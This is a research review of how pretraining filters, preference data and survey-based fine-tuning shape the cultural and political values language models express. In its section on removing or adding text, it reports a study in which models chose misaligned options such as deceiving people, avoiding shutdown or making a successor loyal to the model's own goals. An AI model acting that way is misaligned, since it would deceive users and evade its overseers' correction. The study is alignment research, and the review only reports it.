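According to the paper's description of its method, these removal rates are based on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, not on all text about a group. Suppose 10,000 sentences mention Central America, the filters flag 100 of them, and the Shutterstock list flags 99 of those. The table would show a rate of 99%, but the list would have removed only about 1% of the mentions.

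Selecting sentences this way also distorts comparisons between groups. If slur lists and toxicity classifiers rarely flag text about a region, the Shutterstock list will account for nearly all of that region's flagged sentences, even if it flags only a few. That fits the low Hatebase and Dolma figures for Central America. The table therefore can't show that filters remove Central American text more often than Western European text.

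The published rates don't entirely fit the method either. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for a group would total at least 100%, but for cisgender people they total 77%. The researchers may have used different thresholds at different stages.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. One sentence explained how doctors examine warts. Of the filters, only the Dolma classifier had flagged it, and an annotator objected that removing it would deprive people of health information. The students also wanted to keep a hostile sentence about immigration and the Democratic Party because it expressed a political viewpoint. All three guardrails had flagged that sentence, but none of the filters had.

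The 88.5% is good evidence that these filters catch much text that some readers consider worth keeping, but it isn't an error rate for the web. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and there were only two annotators, whose agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.46). People from other countries might well disagree about which text is worth keeping.

### Text about a culture, by its members, or expressing its values

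A British travel guide to Bali is about Indonesia, but Indonesians didn't write it. The Jakarta blogger's post, written by an Indonesian, expresses a view of family duty but might never mention Indonesia. An Indonesian atheist's essay expresses a view of God that hardly any respondents in the Indonesian survey share.

The two audits of harm filters counted text about groups. One counted named people, and the other counted mentions of gender or region. The studies of school newspapers and personal websites examined text written by groups, but they recorded the writers' areas or self-descriptions, not their opinions. None of these studies sorted text by the values it expresses. An audit could do this by collecting pages for and against divorce, or pages with strict and lenient views of obedience, matching them for subject, length and style, and comparing how many of each a filter keeps.

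These audits show what filters remove, not how the removal affects a trained model's answers. A filter could delete half the pages from a region without changing a model's answer about God, if the remaining pages expressed the same beliefs or if post-training overrode the effect. It could also change the model's answers by removing very few pages, if those pages contained most of the web's writing on a particular view.

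## Does changing the pretraining text change the values a model expresses?

Researchers could test whether a filter changes the values a model expresses by training the same model twice, with and without the filter, and giving both versions a cross-national value survey. Both versions would need the same size, post-training and amount of text, so the researchers would have to replace whatever the filter removed. They would also need several runs of each version and a control version with the same number of pages removed at random, because any change to the text might change some answers.

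Non-exhaustive searches have found no published experiment of this kind on text models. Several teams have done the more expensive part, which is training models on differently filtered text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares filtered with unfiltered training and concludes that, given enough computing power, models do best on unfiltered web text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a differently filtered version of FineWeb2. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) trains Llama 2 7B further on filtered and unfiltered Romanian text. All three measure how well the models perform, not how they answer value questions. Giving the models a values survey would add little to the cost, although models this small may answer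 erratically.

The remaining evidence is indirect, because the experiments changed the training in some other way or measured something other than cultural values.

### State-coordinated news and attitudes to governments

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training text can change a model's attitudes. Its six studies trace Chinese state-coordinated news from web data to the answers of commercial models.

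CulturaX is an open multilingual dataset made from Common Crawl. Researchers compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 531,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with these articles. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

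Commercial models have probably learned from this news too. In the second study, researchers gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of this news. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text.

The third study was an experiment on Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. The researchers gave copies of the model up to 64,000 extra Chinese documents of one kind:

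- news that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted news by topic, year and length
- ordinary web text of similar length

Every copy then went through the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had received no extra Chinese text.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Other state news had a smaller effect, and ordinary Chinese text had the smallest. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web text answered that it is, while the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. Scripted news and other state news covered the same topics in the same language, so the difference between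 their effects probably comes from how the articles present events.

The experiment may overstate the effect the same articles would have in ordinary training, because Llama 2 was trained on them at the end of its pretraining, and models tend to retain text from late in training better. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese, so if commercial models had been trained on the same news, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In a blind comparison of GPT-3.5's answers, nine research assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The pattern also held for GPT-4o and two Claude models, and for questions that real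 users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about each country's leaders and institutions, in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government. For the countries with the most press freedom, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

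This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Two checks make some alternative explanations less likely. The pattern remained when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It was also specific to questions about the country itself, so those countries' languages don't simply produce more favourable answers about every government. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test and both language comparisons with the newest models available at publication and found the same patterns.

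All of this concerns attitudes to governments, only a small part of what value surveys cover. A model could become more favourable to the Communist Party without changing its answers about God, divorce or obedience in children. On trust in institutions, which value surveys also cover, a more favourable answer could even bring the model closer to Chinese respondents, who report unusually high trust.

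Data selection affects how much state-controlled news reaches a model. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb2, counting independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. Among the English articles, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The steepest rise came after late 2024, when many independent outlets began blocking web crawlers. These figures use the 2025 classification of outlets; under the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

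State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the change may have little effect on a model's English answers. Their share is much larger in some smaller languages, at 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. A developer who adds no filter can therefore still get a very different mix of news from one year to the next.

### Different pretrained models, the same preference data

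Post-training might erase any values a model picks up from its pretraining text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this on reward models, which score a language model's answers during preference training. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers, each marked to show which one people preferred.

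The researchers asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score that each model gave to every word in its vocabulary. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did. The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already differed in the same way, before any post-training.

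Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but it remained after 77,000 preference pairs and largely disappeared only after roughly 100,000 or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Other researchers' reward models still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

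The pretrained model can affect the finished assistant in two ways. In theory, preference training changes the probability of each answer as follows, where β sets how strongly the reward counts:

- probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(β × reward)

Suppose a pretrained model is four times as likely to answer "freedom" as to answer "love". If both answers earn the same reward, "freedom" is still four times as likely after training. A reward model built on the same pretrained model may also score "freedom" higher, which would widen the gap.

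These results show that the starting model matters, but not why. Llama and Gemma differ in size, architecture and training method as well as in training text, and their developers have not published the full training data. The controlled experiment also started from versions that had already been post-trained. The researchers did not compare the reward models with any population. A preference for "freedom" over "love" may resemble individualism, but it isn't an answer to a value survey.

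Two other studies also trace such differences to pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pretrained models already represent five kinds of moral concern separately, and that post-training strengthens or weakens these representations without creating them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) measured the political leaning of training documents and found that it correlated strongly with the policy positions of most pretrained models. This correlation is weaker evidence than Waight and colleagues' experiment because other differences among the datasets and models could explain it.

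### Removing text or adding it

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest to the decisive design in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained text models from scratch with and without a filter, but they studied how AI systems behave rather than cultural values. "Alignment" in their title refers to AI safety, and a "misaligned" choice is one such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. The first model learned from unfiltered text. For the second, the researchers used word lists to find documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the data, and replaced them with other documents from the same source. The other two models learned from unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

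Tice and colleagues then gave the pretrained models 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. They had written no synthetic documents for the second group of scenarios.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
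|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering the pretraining text substantially changed how the model answered. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. But the comparison is biased towards addition, because the researchers wrote thousands of documents for each scenario in the first group, while the filter removed favourable accounts of AI along with unfavourable ones. Random guessing would give misaligned answers half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% suggests only a weak tendency in either direction.

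All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. The model that had read about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, so its pretraining text alone would have been a poor guide to its final answers. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

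Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, which may be one reason such experiments are rare. The researchers measured how results varied across eight versions of the prompt, but not across repeated training runs.

Cultural values would also be harder to filter than discussion of AI. A keyword search can find most documents about AI, but views about family duty or authority appear in novels, recipes, court reports and advice columns, often without any word that identifies them.

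### An English-only filter on image models

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested a common training-data filter for models that match pictures with captions. They trained the same model on three versions of a web dataset: only the pictures with English captions, pictures with captions in any language, and that second set with every caption translated into English. They trained three models per version, each on 10 billion picture-caption pairs. The table shows average accuracy.

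| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, whose pictures are mostly Western | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only filter improved accuracy on ImageNet, the test that developers usually report, but reduced it on pictures from the rest of the world. Some models trained on English captions labeled Tehran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Toronto. On Dollar Street, the English-only model was 32.5 percentage points less accurate for the poorest households than for the richest, compared with a gap of 27.4 points for the model trained on translated global data.

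In a smaller test, the researchers first removed about 60% of the data with a quality filter. Accuracy on Dollar Street was then 46.05% with English captions and 48.28% with translated global captions, so the language filter still lowered accuracy. Because both models were trained on quality-filtered data, the test does not measure the effect of the quality filter itself.

Pouget and colleagues measured recognition, such as identifying a stove in a Nigerian kitchen, so their results don't cover values, such as how Nigerians would rate the importance of God. But the experiment shows that a filter can improve a model's scores on standard tests while making it worse at something those tests leave out. FineWeb-Edu's developers used the same kind of standard test to choose its cutoff.

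The order of the data also mattered. Pouget and colleagues switched some models from one dataset to the other partway through training. If the second phase lasted more than about a sixth of the training, it mostly determined the final scores. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. The text used in this last stage, when many developers add what they consider their best material, may therefore matter more than its small share of the total suggests.

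### Tracing answers back to their sources

Researchers can also start from a model's answers and look for the text behind them. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, did this with OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. They had it complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. For every food or garment that the model named, they calculated:

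- contribution score = documents that closely link the item to the culture / all documents that mention the item

An association counted as memorised if one culture's score was far above the others'. By this test, 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments were memorised. The model produced more memorised items for cultures that appeared more often in the training data, and none for some rare cultures. For those, it instead produced items that are common everywhere, such as chicken or jeans, or items from better-known cultures, such as kimonos for Koreans.

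A filter that removes much of what the web contains about a small country could leave a model with little information about specifics such as its foods and clothes. These belong to the outer layers of Hofstede's onion model of culture, whereas values are at its core. A program can count the many documents in which "biryani" appears near "Indian", but it can't count beliefs about children's duties to their parents this way because no such word identifies them.

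*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies a similar method to moral reasoning. It searched the training data of OLMo 2 32B for passages that resemble the model's answers to moral dilemmas in several languages. Most of the matches came from pretraining data, and most were specific to a culture. But a resemblance doesn't prove that a passage caused an answer, and the paper warns that the matches may reflect how moral arguments are phrased rather than where the model learned them.

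Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, compared a model's answers to World Values Survey (WVS) questions before and after a change in its training text, which the other experiments do not do. They turned the questions into 237 sentences with a gap, such as "It is __ to do interesting work", and recorded whether the model preferred "important" or "unimportant". They tested 13 languages with mT5, mainly its smallest version, with 300 million parameters. Then they trained copies of the model further on a few thousand sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible, the Quran or the news.

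Training on even a little text in one language changed the model's answers in others. Training on 2,000 Wikipedia sentences in Persian, for example, changed 24% of its answers in German. Across all the languages, the same amount of Wikipedia or news text changed 7% to 35% of the answers, and religious text changed 9% to 43%.

Choenni and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the training text may not be the main reason for the shifts in answers. Of the English-language news sources, Reuters, which they had picked as politically neutral, tended to change more answers than the *New Yorker* or Fox News. Only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. When two training languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. Religious questions were a possible exception, since the Bible and the Quran differed most in their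 effects on those answers.

Further training brought some languages' answers closer to survey results, but the correlations with human answers were low before and after. A model this small may have had no stable answers, so almost any training would change its answers. The decisive experiment therefore needs a control version with pages removed at random from its training text.

### The weakest link from filter to values

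A filter can change an assistant's values only if it changes the mix of views in the pretraining text, the model's answers reflect that mix, and the difference remains after post-training.

On the first condition, audits have shown that filters favour certain subjects, styles and groups of writers, but they haven't counted the views that remain. The effect depends on the ratio between the shares of pages that survive:

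- ratio of views after filtering = ratio before × (share kept of the first view / share kept of the second)

Suppose a dataset has as many pages that defend divorce as pages that condemn it. A lenient filter that keeps 90% of the first kind and 85% of the second barely changes the balance. A strict filter that keeps 10% and 5% has the same gap of five percentage points, but it leaves twice as many pages defending divorce as condemning it. FineWeb-Edu is a strict filter, so even if its classifier scores one kind only slightly higher, the effect could be large. If the classifier's scores don't depend on a page's view of divorce, the balance stays the same however much the filter removes.

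The third condition has better support. Differences from pretraining persisted after post-training in Tice and colleagues' models, and after substantial preference training in many of Christian and colleagues' reward models. But the differences also shrank, and in one case they reversed.

The evidence is weakest for the second step, in which changing the mix of text changes a model's answers about cultural values. Waight and colleagues showed that text can shift a model's attitudes, and Tice and colleagues showed the same for its choices. In both cases, the largest effects came from adding one-sided text about the subject being tested. A quality filter instead removes pages on every subject, for reasons that have little to do with the opinions in them. In the one experiment here that used WVS questions, many answers changed, but it was unclear whether the changes were connected to what the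 text said.

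## How does the choice of post-training data shape a model's values?

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and developers choose or write most of that text themselves. Researchers can therefore change the data and retrain a model at modest cost, which makes the data's effect on values easier to test than the effect of a pretraining filter.

### How much of the data concerns culture?

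In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used the language model Command A to tag 5.6 million samples from datasets that developers use at different stages of training. The model labelled a sample as cultural if it involved knowledge of a culture, social behaviour, preferences or bias, or general items such as food and holidays.

| Dataset | Use | Cultural samples |
|---|---|---|
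| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction training | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning training | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction training, by a multilingual community | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference training, by a multilingual community | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |

The preference set has a larger cultural share than the instruction set, so the share does not decline at every stage as the paper describes. The drop after pretraining is also partly due to the method. The researchers tagged whole documents from CulturaX but only the users' prompts from the later datasets, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request.

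The mix of subjects explains much of the rest. Maths makes up 42% of the tagged instruction samples and 89% of the reasoning samples, but almost none of the pretraining sample. The cultural share also falls within subjects such as the humanities and arts, where it is 88% in the pretraining sample, 49% in the instruction set and 36% in the preference set.

Human reviewers often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.24 for French samples to 0.57 for Korean ones. The model's agreement with the majority of reviewers ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. Tagging errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 65% and 0.8%, but they might explain the gap between 12% and 18%.

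Most of the samples tagged as cultural also concern facts or general cultural items rather than values, and nearly 95% of translation requests counted as cultural. The percentages indicate where a model could learn about cultures, but they don't show whose values it would learn.

Sahu and colleagues then used the tags to train Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. Further training on only the cultural samples, about 15% of a translated instruction set, raised its score on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, only from 70.8% to 71.0%. It also lowered the model's score on a maths test by 5 points.

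Keeping the whole dataset and adding the tags to each sample worked better. Compared with training on the same data without tags, this raised the NormAd score from 65.4% to 73.4% and the score on BBQ, a test of stereotyping, from 41.3% to 47.3%. The score on a test of everyday cultural knowledge fell by 1 point. The tags also recorded each sample's subject, task, place and language, so the gains may not come from the cultural tags. None of these tests compares a model's answers with a population's survey answers.

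### From a mixture of opinions to a model's values

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled which opinions the training data contained. They used questions from American opinion surveys where two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

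For each pair, they built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Every training question appeared in 25 rewordings, and no prompt named a group.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all of them pretrained models without earlier post-training. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and some copies then went through one or both of these methods:

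- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** has the model produce several answers to a question, eight in this case, and rewards the better ones. If all the answers are the same, the model learns little or nothing.

Two scores describe the result:

- agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)
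- amplification = agreement − group 1's share of the data, if that share is above 50%

If the share is below 50%, the subtraction is reversed. Suppose Democratic answers make up 70% of a training set. On 100 questions, the trained model gives the Democratic answer 84 times, the Republican answer 14 times and neither answer twice. Its agreement with Democrats is 84 / 98, or 0.86, and its amplification is 0.86 − 0.70, or 0.16. A model that matched the mixture would have an agreement of 0.70 and an amplification of 0.

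The next table shows amplification averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. In these runs, only the last training stage used unbalanced data. The final column comes from a separate test that used 11 copies of each model to check whether the last stage could remove a preference for one party.

| Training path | Amplification, questions covered in training | Amplification, other questions | Copies that never reached equal agreement |
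|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 | At most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 | At most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 | 17 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 | 10 of 33 |

On the questions covered in training, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training path. It was strongest when DPO directly followed SFT and weakest when GRPO came last, after DPO. On other questions, the models still moved towards the group with more examples, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data.

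Part of the amplification arises because Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question would count as agreeing with Democrats every time. When they repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, they still found amplification, though less of it, especially after SFT alone.

That check is inconclusive because it compares the model with the groups' real answers, which are often similar. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose one of two options, and the model gives that option a probability of 70%. The formula then gives the maximum score of 1.0 for agreement with Democrats, even though the model has exactly reproduced a 70% mixture. For an assistant that always gives its most probable answer, the effect is real either way, since a modest majority in the data can produce nearly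 uniform answers.

Reasoning before answering largely removed the amplification. The models still learned the preference, but their agreement stayed close to the mixture in the data.

### Undoing a preference, or passing it on

The copies tested in the last column had been trained on answers ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT restored equal agreement in every copy when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO on balanced data changed the copies little, and the most one-sided copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement.

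Combining DPO and GRPO made preferences hardest to remove. GRPO learns only from answers the model itself produces, so a model that never gives the Republican answer probably has little chance to learn it. The three-stage copies had also had two rounds of one-sided training before the correction, while the others had had one. A method that amplifies a preference only a little can therefore still be poor at correcting an existing one.

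Two models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily an instruction reverses their answers. Liu and colleagues instructed models that leaned Democratic after two training stages to ignore the question and choose the Republican answer. This reversed 39% of the Democratic answers from models whose first stage had been balanced, but only 14% from models that had leaned Democratic from the start.

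Preferences can spread even through data that contain no opinions. The researchers asked pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, academic subjects and school maths. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. The smaller models differed in the same direction as their teachers, even on opinion questions that the teachers had not seen in training. Haslett and colleagues suggested that Chinese models lean towards American values partly because some developers trained them on output from GPT models, and this result makes that explanation more plausible.

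These results all concern groups of Americans and questions chosen because the groups' answers differ, but the basic mechanism should carry over to countries. If a training set has three typically Dutch answers for every typically Indonesian one, and the prompts don't name a country, a model trained on it will probably give the Dutch answer most of the time.

The size of the effect may be different with ordinary training sets, which mix many countries and contain few direct answers to survey questions. If the training prompts named the country, the model could learn one answer for Indonesia and another for the Netherlands, and the two would no longer conflict. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a model's default answers than about how well it adapts to a named country.

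### Why common preference data barely change values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly different conclusion, that SFT sets a model's values and preference training rarely changes them much. They tracked how Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The study did not measure how well these positions match a population's.

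Values changed early in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the direction depended on the dataset. Developers use both WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions, but training on either one also changed Llama 3 3B's answers about immigration. WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and 72.3% of its relevant samples were neutral. Training on it raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca is a synthetic set of instructions, and 67% of its relevant samples were supportive. Training on it raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and left the neutral share almost unchanged.

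The researchers then trained the models on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three methods: DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). They describe the changes as minimal, and many were, but not all. With UltraFeedback, support on climate questions rose by 1 point after DPO, 20 after PPO and 27 after SimPO.

To explain the mostly small changes, Bhatia and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets. Most pairs took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style, so training on them had little effect on a model's position. The researchers tested this explanation with 9,453 new pairs, in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO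 left it unchanged. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition.

The two studies are therefore compatible. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, every DPO pair contrasted one group's answer with the other's, so the two answers differed in exactly the opinion being tested, which is seldom true of ordinary preference pairs. Both studies also found that SFT changes a model's values easily and that the model keeps some of its earlier preference after DPO.

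The results for reinforcement learning are harder to compare. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and Bhatia and colleagues found larger changes when they weakened the penalty. Liu and colleagues set the equivalent penalty in GRPO to zero.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons people gave for preferring some chatbot answers to others in 775 PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual content. Even when the preferred and rejected answers expressed very different values, people seldom gave that as the reason. Collecting such preferences from more countries may therefore do little to teach a model those countries' values, unless raters are asked about values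 directly.

### Can developers choose data to fit a country?

Survey answers are the most direct source of training data on cultural values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, used them to correct a model for particular groups. It first asked three models how important God was to people in China, Slovakia and the United States, described by sex, age and education. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was not in the survey data. The table shows the average normalised Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the survey answers.

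| People surveyed in | Bielik 11B (Polish model) | Gemma 3 12B (American model) | Qwen3 4B (Chinese model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

No model's answers were closest to those of its home country or the stand-in for it, and Qwen was further from Chinese respondents than any other model was from any country. The figures for Gemma need checking, however. According to the paper, Gemma answered 7 for nearly every group, but the Chinese average was 2.8. A model that always answered 7 would be at least 0.47 from the Chinese answers, not the reported 0.199.

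The researchers then chose the five groups that Bielik matched worst, all American, and trained it on those groups' most common answers to 236 questions that were not about religion. The training took less than 15 minutes on one processor. On the question about God, the average distance for the five groups fell by 16.8%, and it fell for each of them, so the training had some effect beyond the questions it covered.

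But after training, the five worst-matched groups were all elderly Chinese people. Training on American answers may have made the model rate God as more important for every group, which would improve its match with Americans and worsen its match with the mostly secular Chinese respondents. The study used only one test question, so it can't show whether the model learned anything more specific about American values.

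A model can also produce its own training data. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CultureSPA. It generates questions on cultural topics and has the model answer them with and without a named culture. It then trains the model on the examples where naming the culture changes the answer. The method needs no new survey answers, but it can only strengthen what the model already associates with a culture, including any stereotypes.

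Simulated social interaction has a similar weakness. In CulturePark, models play people from different cultures and talk to one another, and the conversations become training data. Unlike a table of survey results, these conversations contain reasons as well as answers. But the method doesn't require anyone from a culture to agree with what its simulated members say.

### Adapted and regional models against new human answers

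Yao and colleagues compared several of these approaches with answers from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They recruited people with long experience of the culture and sought a mix of ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups, but did not try to match each national population exactly. Participants filled in the Values Survey Module and a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. They also ranked the values that should guide answers to specific questions about family, work and other parts of life.

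The researchers made 22 adapted versions of Qwen3.5-27B, each trained on one kind of data for one country:

| Dataset | What the model learned to produce | Examples per country |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | The country's most common answer | 222–258 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | The country's most common answer | 271–891 |
| CultureLLM | Survey answers to reworded questions | 980–1,000 |
| CulturePark | Opinions from simulated conversations | 626–719 |
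| CAReDiO | Generated answers, refined to be typical and distinctive | 936–2,060 |
| CARE | Model answers that people rated highly | 1,053–1,293 |

They also tested general models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and five regional models: LLM-jp and Swallow for Japan, EXAONE and A.X for South Korea, and SEA-LION for Southeast Asia. The prompts asked for the model's default answer, an answer from the culture's perspective, or an answer as a person with a given demographic profile.

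The models' default answers matched the human samples poorly. Prompts that named the culture or described a person brought general, regional and adapted models closer to the human answers on the Schwartz questionnaire, but a substantial gap remained for all three. The benchmark was the distance between the full human sample and random subsets of it, which is a demanding standard because everyone in a subset also belongs to the full sample. Even so, neither regional development nor training on cultural data made a model an adequate substitute for asking people.

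The simulated answers also matched some members of each culture better than others. They tended to be closer to the answers of adults aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people. In Singapore, they fitted Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture, they were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants valued themselves. A model trained on simulated conversations could learn the same perceived community values.

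Regional models may fall short partly because many do not start from local text. Swallow builds on an OpenAI model and SEA-LION on a Qwen model, so both may keep values from their starting models, as the reward models of Christian and colleagues did. AceGPT, the Arabic model based on Llama 2, matched Americans better than Egyptians even in Arabic. Local post-training can improve a model's use of a language without replacing the opinions it already expresses.

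Survey answers may also be the wrong training material for advice and other everyday uses. Yao and colleagues used each participant's Schwartz questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a specific situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the four cultures, people gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions about law and rights, but much less weight than self-direction on questions about personal life choices. A model trained only on a country's general answers would have to learn such differences between subjects from other data.

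## Can a prompt bring out values that training has suppressed or left out?

A model asked to answer as a Libyan may refuse, or give an answer that few Libyans would give. It may never have learned what Libyans value, or may have learned it wrongly. It may have learned their values but refuse to express them. Or training may have favoured one view so strongly that the model can no longer follow an instruction to express another. These problems look alike in the model's answers but need different remedies. For instance, rewording a prompt can get around some refusals, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

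### Knowledge that a prompt leaves unused

A model may know the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on local-language questions with no other context and on English questions that named the culture. Models did better when the prompt named the culture, and adding a single word from the culture to the local-language prompt removed much of the difference. Without such context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities. Naming the culture also made the answers more stereotyped.

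A model's weak command of a language can also hide its knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models in English and in local languages, using questions about 13 places and questions unrelated to any culture. The culturally neutral questions showed how much each model's performance fell because of the language alone. After adjusting for that drop, the paper found that models nearly always had better access to local knowledge in the local language.

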